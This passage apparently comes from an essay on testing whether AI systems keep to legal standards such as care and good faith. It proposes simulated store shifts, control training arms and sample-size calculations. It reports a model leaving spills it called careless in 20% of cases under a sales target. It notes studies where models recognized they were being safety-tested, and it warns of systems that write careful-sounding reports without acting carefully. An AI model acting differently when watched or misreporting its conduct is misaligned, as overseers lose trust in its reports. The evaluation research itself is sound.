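When acting as manager, the model left the spill in 160 (20%) of the 800 situations in which it had said that leaving it was careless. Even if courts would have agreed with all of its separate answers, a prediction test would have given it a perfect score and missed those 160 decisions. The researchers could then remove the sales target and repeat the shifts. If the rate fell sharply, the target was causing most of the problem.

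To find out whether court-derived labels change conduct, the researchers would test three copies of the model. One would get no further training, one would train on labelled examples from spill cases, and one would train on the same examples with the labels shuffled at random. The shuffled copy would measure any increase in alertness to spills that comes just from reading thousands of spill cases. If the correctly labelled copy gave better answers but still left 20% of the spills it called careless to leave, training would have improved its knowledge of the standard but not its conduct. The researchers should also test all three copies on a different standard, such as good faith in the flour contract, to see whether any improvement carries over.

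Evaluators would need to compare the model's reports with what happened in the simulation, since a system that learned only to write better incident reports would seem careful without acting more carefully. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models recognized that they were taking a safety test, so the simulated shifts should also be hard to tell from real work.

Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance as one of the choices developers face, and that level determines how large the test must be. If a system made no careless decision in 300 simulated shifts, its true rate of carelessness could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A chain of 1,000 stores running the same system could then have as many as ten careless shifts a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developers would need about 3,000 shifts without a failure.

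### Training data and test data

Good results from general models weaken the argument for building large sets of labelled opinions. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment had no special training on hidden contract terms, yet they beat experienced lawyers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied a choice-of-law standard without error. Labels from opinions that were probably already in such models' training data may add little.

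The weaknesses in these experiments suggest that smaller, more selective datasets would be better. Models did worst on unusual contract terms and reacted too strongly to custom and cost, so examples in which the ordinary answer is wrong, or in which judges explain how much weight a fact deserves, would be more useful than additional typical cases. Labels could still be valuable as rewards if they made a system more likely to use knowledge it already has. But a developer could try using a general model's own judgements as the reward, which would cost far less, and keep the court decisions for checking them.

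The argument for special tests doesn't weaken in the same way. A high score on choice of law is little evidence of how a system will score on loyalty. Developers can't learn from either score, or from tests of general ability, whether a system will keep to a standard when doing so costs its operator money. A more capable system that ignored a duty could also do so more effectively.

Tests also need more cases and more careful labels as models improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that scores 78% and one that scores 60%, researchers need about 100 cases for each model. To distinguish 97% from 95%, they need about 1,500 for each, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same cases. When scores are that close, wrong labels on 3% of the cases could reverse the models' ranking. A label that mistakes a denied motion to dismiss for a finding of carelessness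 does limited harm among 100,000 training examples but matters a great deal in a test meant to detect a two-point difference.

The best test cases were decided after the model's training data ended. Courts publish new opinions every day, so there are always new cases to use, but each new model needs a fresh set. Each test case needs as full a record as a training example does, but lawyers can check a few thousand records by hand, which they couldn't do with hundreds of thousands.
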